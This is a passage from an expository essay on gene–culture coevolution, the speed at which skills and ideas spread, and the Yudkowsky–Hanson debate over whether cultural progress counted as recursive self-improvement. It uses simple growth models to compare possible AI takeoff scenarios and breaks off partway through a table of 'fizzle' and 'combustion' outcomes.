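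They simulated 50 groups, starting with ten animals each, for 200,000 generations. That is five to six million years at the length of a human generation. Each animal inherits a brain size and a set of tendencies to learn alone or from others, and it cannot know more than its brain can hold. Its risk of dying before it reproduces is

(*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

where *b* is brain size, *a* is knowledge and λ is how much knowledge helps survival. If λ is 1, an animal with a brain of size 50 that is full of knowledge has a 9% risk of dying. An animal with the same knowledge and a brain of size 60 has a 16% risk. Spare capacity is a handicap until there is something to fill it with. In return, animals that know more can have more offspring, and groups that know more can support more members.

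Each run of the simulation produces something like a species. The table gives the correlation between average brain size and three other features, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Brain size compared with | Simulated species that mostly learn from others | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Real primates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
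| Amount of social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |

The first row may help explain why brain size and group size go together in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores, which learn less from each other. But biologists already knew about the primate correlations, so matching them is a weaker test than predicting something new. The real correlation for social learning also falls to 0.36 after allowing for similarities between related species. The last row fits poorly because, in the simulation, bigger brains went with a longer youth only in species that depended almost entirely on social learning, which most primates do not.

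### When the loop takes off

Muthukrishna and colleagues define a species as having cumulative culture when an animal would have less than a 0.1% chance of working out by itself what the average member of its group knows. Few simulated species met this criterion.

Accurate copying mattered most. If all the animals began as solitary learners, which is closer to the truth, they had to keep nearly 100% of what they copied. If they all began as social learners, a little over 85% could be enough. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because some of them had to produce the first knowledge worth copying, but if they were too good at it, copying had little advantage. Finally, knowledge had to be useful enough in their environment to outweigh the demands of a large brain.

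The last condition is that reproduction is shared fairly evenly, as in mostly monogamous groups. The loop rarely started if the most knowledgeable animals had nearly all the offspring. Brains then grew quickly through solitary learning, but the population lost the variation it needed to move to social learning, and it often died out.

Even a successful loop has limits, because a brain's demands on the body rise faster than its size and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that humans then found other ways to hold more knowledge, such as dividing it among specialists, schooling, and having children later. They also note that if people began to copy less accurately, selection would favour smaller brains again.

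In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) built a separate simulation and also found such a runaway process plausible. It was more likely when some learned behaviours helped individuals and others helped the group.

These simulations show that the loop could have worked, but the archaeological record is harder to interpret. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, point out that stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years. They take this as the best evidence that genes once held culture back. Such slow change is also hard to explain under the cultural brain hypothesis, since brains grew a great deal in that time. People may have been accumulating knowledge about plants, animals or fire, but this would leave few traces, which would make the hypothesis difficult to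 check.

### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence about recent change. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequency rose or fell steadily by more than people's relatedness to each other would predict, and found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. Variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation were especially likely to show selection, and selection on these traits became stronger in the Bronze Age. Plausible reasons are larger populations, new diets and life alongside animals, which all came from culture.

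In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) extended the search to East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They tested 7,244 people, including those from Europe, and found 31 clear signals of natural selection.

No single genetic variant has much effect on a trait like schooling, so geneticists use polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people alive today. Akbari and colleagues found that over ten thousand years the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence-test results, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago.

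The change in the variants themselves is probably real. Akbari and colleagues got a similar result for schooling when they used weights from East Asian studies, which the mixing of ancient European peoples could not have distorted. Studies comparing members of the same family gave weaker support.

### Why a polygenic score is not a measure of ability

This does not show that people became cleverer, because the weights in a score reflect which variants go with success in modern, industrial societies and may not apply elsewhere. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that kept red-haired children out of school. Variants for red hair would predict less schooling there without affecting anyone's ability to learn. Schools and intelligence tests did not exist for most of the period that Akbari and colleagues studied, so nobody knows how the same variants affected Neolithic farmers.

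Selection may also have favoured the variants for some other reason. Variants linked to higher test scores, income and schooling overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of diabetes. If farmers with a different metabolism had more surviving children, the genetic score for schooling could have risen as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic score for brain volume, although it is correlated with the one for schooling.

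Comparisons between populations have further problems. The variants in a score are often just markers that tend to be inherited with the variants that affect the trait, and these pairings differ between populations. Differences in ancestry can also look like selection. When Akbari and colleagues tested the score for height without correcting for ancestry, they found a very strong trend that disappeared after the correction. A gap in average scores between two populations or eras is therefore weak evidence of a gap in ability.

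A population's average genetic score for a trait can fall while the trait itself rises. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average score for schooling had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Over the same period, Icelanders came to spend many more years at school. Akbari and colleagues cite Iceland as evidence that selection can reverse direction.

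### Have brains been shrinking?

In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued from 985 fossil and modern skulls that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge held by the group, and compared humans with ants. Brian Villmoore and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few from the time of the proposed decline. They reanalyzed the data and found no decline in the last 30,000 years. In 2023 DeSilva and colleagues maintained that brains had shrunk, but treated the date and the cause as open questions.

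Muthukrishna and colleagues had already mentioned evidence that human brains shrank over the last 10,000 to 20,000 years. In their simulation, brains shrink for a while when social learners replace solitary ones, because copying requires less brain than working everything out. But humans had surely become social learners long before farming, and their bodies became smaller too. For now, the shrinkage is poor evidence for or against the idea that culture made large brains less necessary.

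### Selection compared with teaching

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how fast selection can change a trait:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. The selection differential is how far the average parent is above the population average, counting each parent once per child. If the heritability is 0.4 and the selection differential is 0.1 standard deviations, the population average rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one standard deviation takes 25 generations, or about 700 years, if selection stays equally strong throughout.

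On an IQ scale, 0.04 standard deviations is 0.6 points. Selection at this rate would take two generations to raise the average by 1.2 points, the lowest estimate for the effect of one extra year of education in the earlier section on schooling. The Norwegian school reform raised the average score by 0.6 points within a few years. The ancient-DNA trend was far slower than the example, at roughly 0.002 standard deviations of the test-result score per generation.

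Schooling may mainly improve particular skills, and each generation has to be taught again, whereas children inherit genetic changes without being taught.

Waring and Wood apply the same equation to culture in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, dividing by generation time to get a rate per year. A cultural generation is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be very short. Learners can also choose unusually good teachers, and teachers can correct mistakes. In an invented example, pupils learn from people one standard deviation above average, keep 0.4 of that advantage, and start teaching after five years. The rate is then 0.4 × 1 / 5 = 0.08 standard deviations per year, over 50 times the rate in the genetic example. That pace could not last unless people kept finding better methods to teach.

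### Is culture replacing genes?

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, conclude that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way humans adapt. They call one mechanism "cultural pre-emption", in which people solve a problem before natural selection can. Yogurt, for example, reduces the advantage of being able to digest fresh milk. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, which slightly weakens selection against the traits that make birth difficult.

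They also argue that the most useful cultural adaptations, such as medicine and education, belong to groups, so a person's survival depends more and more on the society they live in. They published a fuller version of the theory in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. Waring says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that human evolution "seems to be changing gears".

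Waring and Wood's claim about speed is well supported, but their claim that culture is replacing genes is harder to assess. They propose to measure how much of the variation in people's traits comes from culture and how much from genes, and how much of the variation in survival and reproduction lies between groups. Testing the theory would require tracking both measures over a long period.

The ancient DNA also complicates the idea that culture pre-empts genetic adaptation. Farming and denser settlement seem to have intensified selection on immunity, so culture drove some genetic adaptation as well as making some unnecessary. Genetic and cultural adaptation could both have sped up while culture's share of the total grew. But on the evidence so far, genetic change is far too slow to explain why people today can solve so many problems that people a few centuries ago could not.

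## How fast can a new way of thinking spread?

Culture can change a population much faster than genes can, but that may still mean anything from a few years to several centuries. In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault calculated how quickly the dimensions of artefacts such as pots and stone points had changed, and compared this with published rates of change in animal bodies. Both kinds of change look faster over short periods, because increases and decreases partly cancel out over long ones. After allowing for this, he found that technology had changed about 50 times as fast as animal bodies. Technological change remained faster when he also allowed for the length of each species' generations.

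These figures describe objects, and a potter can make the next pot thinner straight away. A new way of thinking takes longer to spread because people have to learn it, and the delay depends heavily on who teaches whom.

### Parents, teachers and peers

Learning from parents is usually the slowest route. If each child copies one parent, a skill spreads only when people who have it raise more children. With an advantage of 3% per generation, as in the earlier example of the gene variant for digesting milk, the skill would take about 155 generations, or more than 4,000 years, to spread from 1% of people to half. It spreads much faster if one parent who has it can teach all the children. While the skill is rare, most people who have it marry someone who doesn't, so its share nearly doubles each generation. It then goes from 1% to half in about six generations, or 170 years.

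A teacher can have dozens of pupils, so a society with enough teachers can pass a skill to all its children within a generation. But it has to train the teachers first, and people who have already left school aren't taught it.

Peers can teach each other a skill without waiting for a new generation to grow up. If everyone who has the skill teaches one more person each year, it spreads from one person in a thousand to half the population in about nine years. The Cherokee script spread roughly this way. Sequoyah completed it around 1821, with a character for each syllable, and adults taught it to each other, mostly outside schools. By 1828 the Cherokee had a newspaper that used the script. However, these adults already spoke the language and had only about 85 characters to learn. Algebra takes far longer to learn, and few adults have the time to teach it to their friends.

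### A skill taught only to children

Cohort replacement is change in a population that comes from new generations succeeding old ones, not from individuals changing. To work out its pace in a simple case, suppose schools start teaching a skill to every six-year-old in year 0, and nobody else ever learns it. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of people at every age and everyone lives to 80.

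The first pupils turn 20 in year 14, so no adult has the skill before then. After that, people who have it replace one sixtieth of the adults aged 20 to 80 each year. The share of adults with the skill in year *t* is therefore (*t* − 14)/60.

| Year | Adults aged 20 to 80 with the skill |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | None |
| 29 | 25% |
| 44 | 50% |
| 59 | 75% |
| 74 | 100% |

The teaching in this example works perfectly from the first day, and nobody objects to it. If schools reached only half of children, it would not be until year 74 that half of adults had the skill.

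Teaching older people makes the skill spread much faster. If classes each year reach 2% of the people who were too old in year 0 and still lack the skill, half of adults have it by about year 25 instead of year 44.

### Do adults change their minds?

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show how often adults permanently change their opinions. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 items that American adults answered three times over four years in the General Social Survey. If people change their minds permanently, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they only waver around a fixed view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

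One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 would have given their new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

About 40% of the items showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed little. Where age made a consistent difference, people under about 30 usually changed more. Views on gay rights were an exception, since adults of all ages seem to have revised them while politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

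An important limitation of their method is that it does not count a shift that moves everyone's answers equally. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) partly addressed this in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* by using a different statistical model. They split the same data into 536 sets, one for each item in each group of respondents. Settled views were the better explanation for 71% of the sets, and lasting change for 16%. A model with no lasting change in either individuals or the average fitted 83% of the sets acceptably.

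Four years is also a short time. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people moved by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, an adult would move less than half a standard deviation in sixty years. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. Their own analysis of 609 items from five countries also found that lasting change was common but generally small. In the United States, it was smaller among college graduates than among other people.

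These surveys mostly measure opinions, so they are better evidence of resistance to new ideas than of how hard it is to learn a skill. Someone who has opposed abortion for thirty years may still learn to use a spreadsheet in a month.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The science blog Nintil quotes two earlier scientists who expected the same of their own theories. Charles Darwin put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists", and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier was pleased that the young no longer believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

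In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on the British scientists who lived through the debate over Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. Those who had accepted evolution by 1869 averaged about 40 years old when the book came out, and those who still rejected it averaged about 48. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the idea.

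The speed of the change also counts against Planck's claim. According to the historian Edward Larson, by 1868 the idea that species descend from earlier species was well on its way to replacing the belief that God had created each one separately. In the worked example, only 15% of adults are replaced in nine years, so most of the scientists who accepted evolution in that time must have changed their minds.

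Peter Messeri's 1988 study contradicted Planck more strongly. He reported that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) suggest that such revolutions may be poor places to look for resistance, because a scientist who ignores a major discovery has a lot to lose. They studied routine research in the life sciences instead. They identified 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software to group papers on similar topics into 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar leading scientists who were still alive.

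After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The extra papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They drew on more recent research and were unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

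Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. The leading scientists had apparently not kept them out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders also entered less where the scientist's close collaborators still held influential positions.

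The study shows that an eminent person can hold back new approaches. It does not show that older people cannot accept them, although its title suggests a confirmation of Planck. The newcomers were outsiders to the subfield and not necessarily young. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively early, while the deaths of older ones made little difference. The new papers did not generally overturn earlier work, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

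### What turnover gains and loses

Age seems to matter more for producing new ideas than for accepting them. The University of Pittsburgh (2026) describes a "nostalgia effect", in which older scientists produce fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones. Its example is Albert Einstein, who transformed physics in his twenties and later fought against quantum mechanics. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analyzed 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.

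Turnover among researchers has probably slowed enough to affect how fast new ways of thinking spread. Nintil reports that the average age at which researchers won their first major NIH grant rose from under 36 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. This is partly because newcomers have more to learn, as an earlier section explained. Since 1994, American universities have also been unable to make professors retire at 70.

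Faster turnover would also have disadvantages. The same research on ageing suggests that scientists get better with age at linking work that nobody had connected before, as Steimer explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the papers most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually heads the laboratory. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* reports that researchers close to an innovator adopt the innovator's ideas most when the innovator is young, while more distant researchers adopt them most when the innovator is in mid-career.

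In Azoulay and colleagues' study, the fall in collaborators' papers after the deaths largely offset the rise in outsiders' papers. The outsiders wrote no more in total than before, so their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

New generations don't always prefer the better theory. Natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species evolve, lost ground among biologists until about 1900. By then, many biologists who had grown up with the idea doubted it. The theory recovered only after researchers worked out how it fitted with genetics.

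### Arabic numerals in Europe

Monks in northern Spain copied the nine Hindu-Arabic digits into a manuscript in 976. In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa (Fibonacci) published *Liber Abaci*, which explained how to calculate with these digits and zero and how to use them in trade. By about 1340 Florence had six schools teaching this arithmetic to more than a thousand boys, according to the chronicler Giovanni Villani. The first printed arithmetic textbook in Europe appeared in Treviso in 1478, but many English account books still used Roman numerals well into the 16th century.

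Slow teaching cannot explain most of this delay. A boy typically spent about two years at one of the Florentine schools. The worked example suggests that even if schools had taught only children, the numerals could have reached every adult in 74 years. Instead, they took about three centuries after Fibonacci's book to become standard even among educated people.

Lack of need was probably more important. A farmer had little to calculate, and a clerk could already manage with Roman numerals and a counting board. The new methods were most useful to merchants who dealt with interest and foreign currencies, and Italian merchants were among the first to adopt them. Robert Recorde's popular English textbook of 1543 still taught calculation with both the pen and the counting board.

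Cost mattered too, because written calculation uses up paper, whereas counters can be used again. Paper was expensive in Europe until mills became common.

The new figures also met some resistance. In 1299 the guild of money changers in Florence banned its members from using them in their accounts. The usual explanation is that digits are easy to alter, for example by turning a 0 into a 6. If that is right, the guild had a practical reason for the ban. People still write the amount on a cheque in words for much the same reason.

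Historians cannot measure how much each obstacle contributed. But the numerals spread first among people who had a strong reason to use them, which suggests that a lack of demand, rather than an inability to learn them, usually limited their spread.

### The rise of mass literacy

Learning to read takes longer than learning the digits, but Sweden achieved nearly universal reading with few schools. A church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read, and parents did most of the teaching. Clergy tested each household regularly and could refuse communion, and therefore marriage, to people who failed. By the late 1700s most Swedish adults could read a religious text, but far fewer could write, a skill the clergy did not test. A skill that parents teach spreads slowly when it depends on the families who have it raising more children than others, but it can spread quickly when an institution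 makes every family teach it.

In England, the best long record comes from marriage registers, which brides and grooms signed with either a name or a mark.

| Year | Grooms who signed their names | Brides who signed their names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1840 | About 67% | About 51% |
| 1870 | About 80% | About 73% |
| 1900 | About 97% | About 97% |

Parliament began to set up public elementary schools only in 1870 and made attendance compulsory throughout the country in 1880. So most of the couples who signed in 1870 had learned at church schools, at private schools or at home. Cheaper print and more jobs that involved paperwork had given families a reason to pay for lessons or do without a child's wages. Because most people marry young, the share who could sign was higher in the registers than among all adults. In 1900, many older people still could not sign their names.

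The Soviet Union tried to avoid this lag by teaching adults. A 1919 decree ordered everyone aged 8 to 50 who could not read to learn. Literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from about 57% in the 1926 census to 87% in the 1939 census. If all ages were equally common, younger people would have replaced only about 30% of that age group in those twelve years. Replacement alone could then explain the rise only if nearly everyone who turned 50 had been illiterate and every child could read. Many adults must therefore have learned to read, although the official figures may be too high and the tests were easy.

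## Was cultural progress already recursive self-improvement?

People who could read and calculate founded scientific societies and journals, which helped others make discoveries faster. This looks like recursive self-improvement, since people were repeatedly improving their own means of improving. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that it wasn't, because the brains doing the work stayed the same.

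Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating "foom", meaning a very fast, local rise in an AI system's ability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, with world output perhaps doubling every month, but he thought the gains would be spread across the whole economy. If human culture was already recursive self-improvement, its history gives some idea of what to expect from AI; otherwise, AI could follow a very different path.

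### Five levels

Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, and evolving a better cat does not change that cycle. He later divided human problem-solving into five levels.

| Level | Human example | Change in the last 10,000 years, according to Yudkowsky |
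| --- | --- | --- |
| Metacognitive: what builds the brain | Natural selection | Almost none |
| Cognitive: the brain's own algorithms | The way the brain turns light into a picture of objects | Almost none |
| Metaknowledge: knowledge about how to think | Science and mathematics | A few very important advances |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Enormous |
| Object level: particular problems | Designing a bridge | Enormous |

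A change at one level affects everything below it. A better bridge design improves bridges, while a better scientific method helps with bridges, medicines and much else. But engineers and scientists both think with neural machinery that they did not design and cannot rewrite. Yudkowsky called this machinery a protected level, meaning a part of an improving process that makes the improvements but is not changed by them.

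He pointed out that whoever first stated Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities from evidence, did not start thinking that way automatically. No training can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein either, which he took as a sign that small genetic differences between brains matter a great deal. But the Einstein example also supports the other side, since someone with Einstein's brain could not have worked out relativity 10,000 years ago.

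An AI system might have no such protected level. Suppose a programmer asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary problem for the system, like designing a bridge. But if the new method is better than its own, the system can install it and tackle the next problem with a better memory, so work at the bottom level changes the level that does the thinking.

Yudkowsky accepted that the protection could be partial. If new drugs each raised people's IQ by five points, he could believe that the world economy would double every seven years or so, about twice as fast as it did then. He expected a far bigger change from a system that could redesign all of its own thinking.

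Learning to read also changes the brain, as an earlier section described. Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection by saying that "constant brains" meant constant rules for learning, not constant connections between brain cells. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that less stayed constant than his table of levels suggests. If Heyes is right, people built imitation and mindreading through culture and then used them to learn almost everything else. Those abilities belong on the second level, so culture would have changed more than knowledge about how to think, though it would still have left the brain's basic learning rules unchanged.

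### Bonds and compilers

Yudkowsky used investment to explain why it matters whether gains feed back into the process that produces them. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total received is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the yearly income also grows, and the total rises exponentially.

He replaced *y* = *f*(*t*), where the total gain so far, *y*, depends only on the time passed, *t*, with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the rate at which *y* grows depends on how large it already is. For the bond, the straight line *y* = *mt* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is an exponential curve.

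A single reinvestment does not produce exponential growth. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year, their income rises to $100,500, and their total earnings still grow in a straight line. A $100,000 bond fund that earns 5% interest and always reinvests 80% of it grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years. By analogy, an invention that speeds up research once matters much less than a habit of using part of every gain to improve research again.

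The gains from a self-improvement loop can shrink with each round. An optimising compiler is a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run and makes them faster. It can also process itself. Suppose it runs out of time before it has tried every possible improvement, and its first attempt makes it 20% faster. It can then do 20% more optimising in the same time, which raises the total gain from 20% to 24%. The next round raises it to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%.

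The feedback multiplier *k* is 0.2 in this example, because each gain leads to a further gain one fifth as large. The total gain is 20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%.

Yudkowsky's real example was Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it had other rules for improving all of its rules, including the improvement rules themselves. It won the game's championship without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, yet it soon ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help. So a system can modify its own methods of improvement and still have a *k* well below 1.

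### Must a closed loop die out or explode?

Yudkowsky conceded that in human culture, by contrast, knowledge had produced more knowledge with *k* above 1 while brains stayed roughly constant. He also accepted that science and specialised professions had raised the rate of progress. He therefore agreed with people who called this an intelligence explosion that culture had feedback, but disagreed with them about what would happen if the results also improved the thinker.

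He argued that such a loop should either die out, like the compiler's, or explode. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had produced steadily better brains, and brains that stayed the same had then produced exponential or faster progress. If that progress were used to improve the brains themselves, he thought growth would be steady and slow enough for people to follow only under "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

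Yudkowsky illustrated the explosion with computer chips. In his example, human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were software running on those computers, the second doubling would take nine months and the third four and a half, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Physics would prevent that, and he did not offer the example as a forecast.

The equations allow outcomes other than progress dying out or exploding. Suppose a system's ability, *y*, starts at 1 and multiplies the speed of its own research. The outcome then depends on how progress would go if the researchers never got faster.

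| Rate of progress with unchanging researchers | Rate once gains speed up the researchers | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/*y* (each gain makes the next much harder) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1/√*y* (each gain makes the next somewhat harder) | √*y* | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 (constant) | *y* | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| *y* (each gain makes the next easier) | *y*² | Infinite | – |

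The chip example is the bottom row. In the top two rows, improvement never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A wide range of laws of diminishing returns would produce these outcomes, as long as problems get harder fast enough.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that history rules out the upper rows, since unchanging human brains have produced exponential progress. But whether progress has been exponential depends on what one measures. In a postscript to the same post, he wrote that the output of goods was clearly exponential, but he wasn't sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. The number of researchers has also grown, which accounts for part of the progress.

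In his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about science. He suspected that in many fields, exponentially growing investment was producing only roughly constant progress each year. If so, a fixed number of researchers would make less and less progress, as in the top two rows. He blamed social problems among researchers, which an AI system might not have, but also mentioned the simpler explanation that later science is harder. His equations show why feedback into the thinker could matter a great deal, but not which row describes AI.

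### Do the big jumps in history match the levels?

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's first post the same day and derived a prediction from it. If changes at higher levels matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with the start of natural selection and of human culture. Smaller jumps should have come with cells and sex in biology and with writing and science in human history, and everything else should have mattered less.

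Hanson did not think the record fitted Yudkowsky's account. One list of five dramatic events in the fossil record ran from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. By Hanson's count, perhaps two of the five were changes like cells or sex, and none was a change of the highest kind. He also argued that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a roughly similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's account seemed to imply that the first increase should have been by far the largest.

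The causes did not seem to match either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help farmers. Hanson thought that people took up farming once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that the crucial change behind industry was the formation of networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

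Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to make such a prediction. He thought farming mattered because it fed about a hundred times as many people and its surpluses supported cities and specialists, who then invented writing. He called this a cascade, in which one development leads to a different one. He added that changes to the methods of improvement are rare, so most of the historical record consists of ordinary inventions that make other inventions possible.

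Yudkowsky also doubted that growth was the right thing to measure. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy, it will replace the old kind, but the same supply of prey will support fewer wolves. Similarly, a better weapon is an advance in design that may leave fewer people alive. He wanted to measure how quickly useful new designs appear and replace old ones.

Hanson reasonably asked why, if changes at the higher levels had not generally caused past speed-ups, anyone should expect the next such change to cause one. He also asked how anyone could have much confidence in ideas they could not connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky said the answer depended on how precise a prediction one wanted. He argued that he needed less evidence to doubt that AI progress would be smooth than Hanson needed to estimate how often a future economy would double.

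The wolf example shows that Hanson's test was indirect, and three transitions and five fossil events are very few data points. But Yudkowsky's defence makes his own account hard to test against history, because it allows a large jump to come from any level and an important change in methods to produce no visible jump. Farming also fits poorly with the idea of separate levels, since it was an ordinary invention about food but greatly increased the amount of thinking that people did.

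Yudkowsky and Hanson had moved closer by the end of this part of the exchange. Yudkowsky denied that an invention's impact is proportional to its level, and Hanson accepted that changes to methods may well be bigger on average than other innovations. When Yudkowsky suggested that economists treat discoveries as coming from outside their models, Hanson and another reader pointed him to research on how growth generates new ideas, and he withdrew the remark.

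### What counts as recursive?

Hanson also asked why only changes to the architecture of a mind should be called recursive. Many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept. Plant breeding, for example, let farmers change their crops as well as how they grew them. Each new thing people can change gives them new ways to improve everything else.

Yudkowsky replied that inventing farming and rewriting one's own program are different enough to need separate names, whether or not their effects turn out to be similar. He thought people who called both "recursive self-improvement" were assuming an answer to the question under debate. That is fair, but anyone who treats his narrower use of the term as evidence that the effects will differ is also assuming an answer.

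Hanson then complained that the definition kept shifting. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, people have to show that a system's growth will accelerate before they call it recursive. If it means a loop in which several things each help the next to grow, many systems qualify, but their growth does not always accelerate.

Yudkowsky said he meant the change from *y* = *f*(*t*) to d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), rather than either of these. Hanson objected that an equation either has this form or does not, so it made no sense for Yudkowsky to call the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's work "not recursive enough". Hanson added that Yudkowsky went back to talking about loops when he discussed real chip-makers.

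Yudkowsky's final answer was that recursion describes a difference between two versions of a system. He proposed telling them apart by giving the researchers much better or much worse tools and seeing whether their progress changes enormously or only slightly. Hanson replied that he saw no clear line between "enormously" and "slightly" outside a very simple model.

Hanson was right that the definition had shifted, but this last version is the most useful because it relies on a measurement rather than on what anyone calls recursive. It can also supply the missing dividing line, which is whether doubling a system's ability doubles its rate of improvement. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the rate more than doubles, and more time if it less than doubles. In the table above, doubling ability makes improvement 41% faster in the second row, twice as fast in the third, and four times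 as fast in the fourth. The measurement would be difficult in real systems because they have many kinds of ability.

### People, companies and machines

A more radical view is that the intelligence explosion has already begun. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler, who also commented on Yudkowsky's posts, accepts that individual humans are not getting more intelligent. He considers this irrelevant because networks of people and machines design modern computers, and both the networks and the machines are improving. He thinks machines will gradually take over more of the work, so self-improvement will have no sudden start.

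In a separate talk, Tyler uses companies as his main example. A company can improve its software, methods and organisation. He admits that human brains are the hard part to upgrade, but a company can replace them one at a time through automation.

Much of this disagreement, like the debate over extended cognition, is about where to draw the boundary of the system. If the group is what improves, then cultural progress was self-improvement in an ordinary sense.

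But one unchanged part can limit the speed of the whole process, wherever one draws the boundary. Suppose a design takes ten hours, five of which are human thought. Making everything else ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half hours. Making the thinking ten times faster too cuts it to one hour. So companies may already improve themselves, as Tyler says, even if replacing the last slow part would matter far more than the earlier steps did, as Yudkowsky says. Whether the change will be gradual, as Tyler expects, depends on how evenly automation spreads across tasks, which is a factual question.

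### Extrapolating trends or modelling causes

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He described three outcomes, depending on the return from investing intelligence in more intelligence.

| Outcome | Feedback multiplier | What would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fizzle | *k* below 1 | Each improvement makes the next too hard, and AI never replaces most skilled thinkers |
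| Combustion | *k* slightly above 1 | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy |
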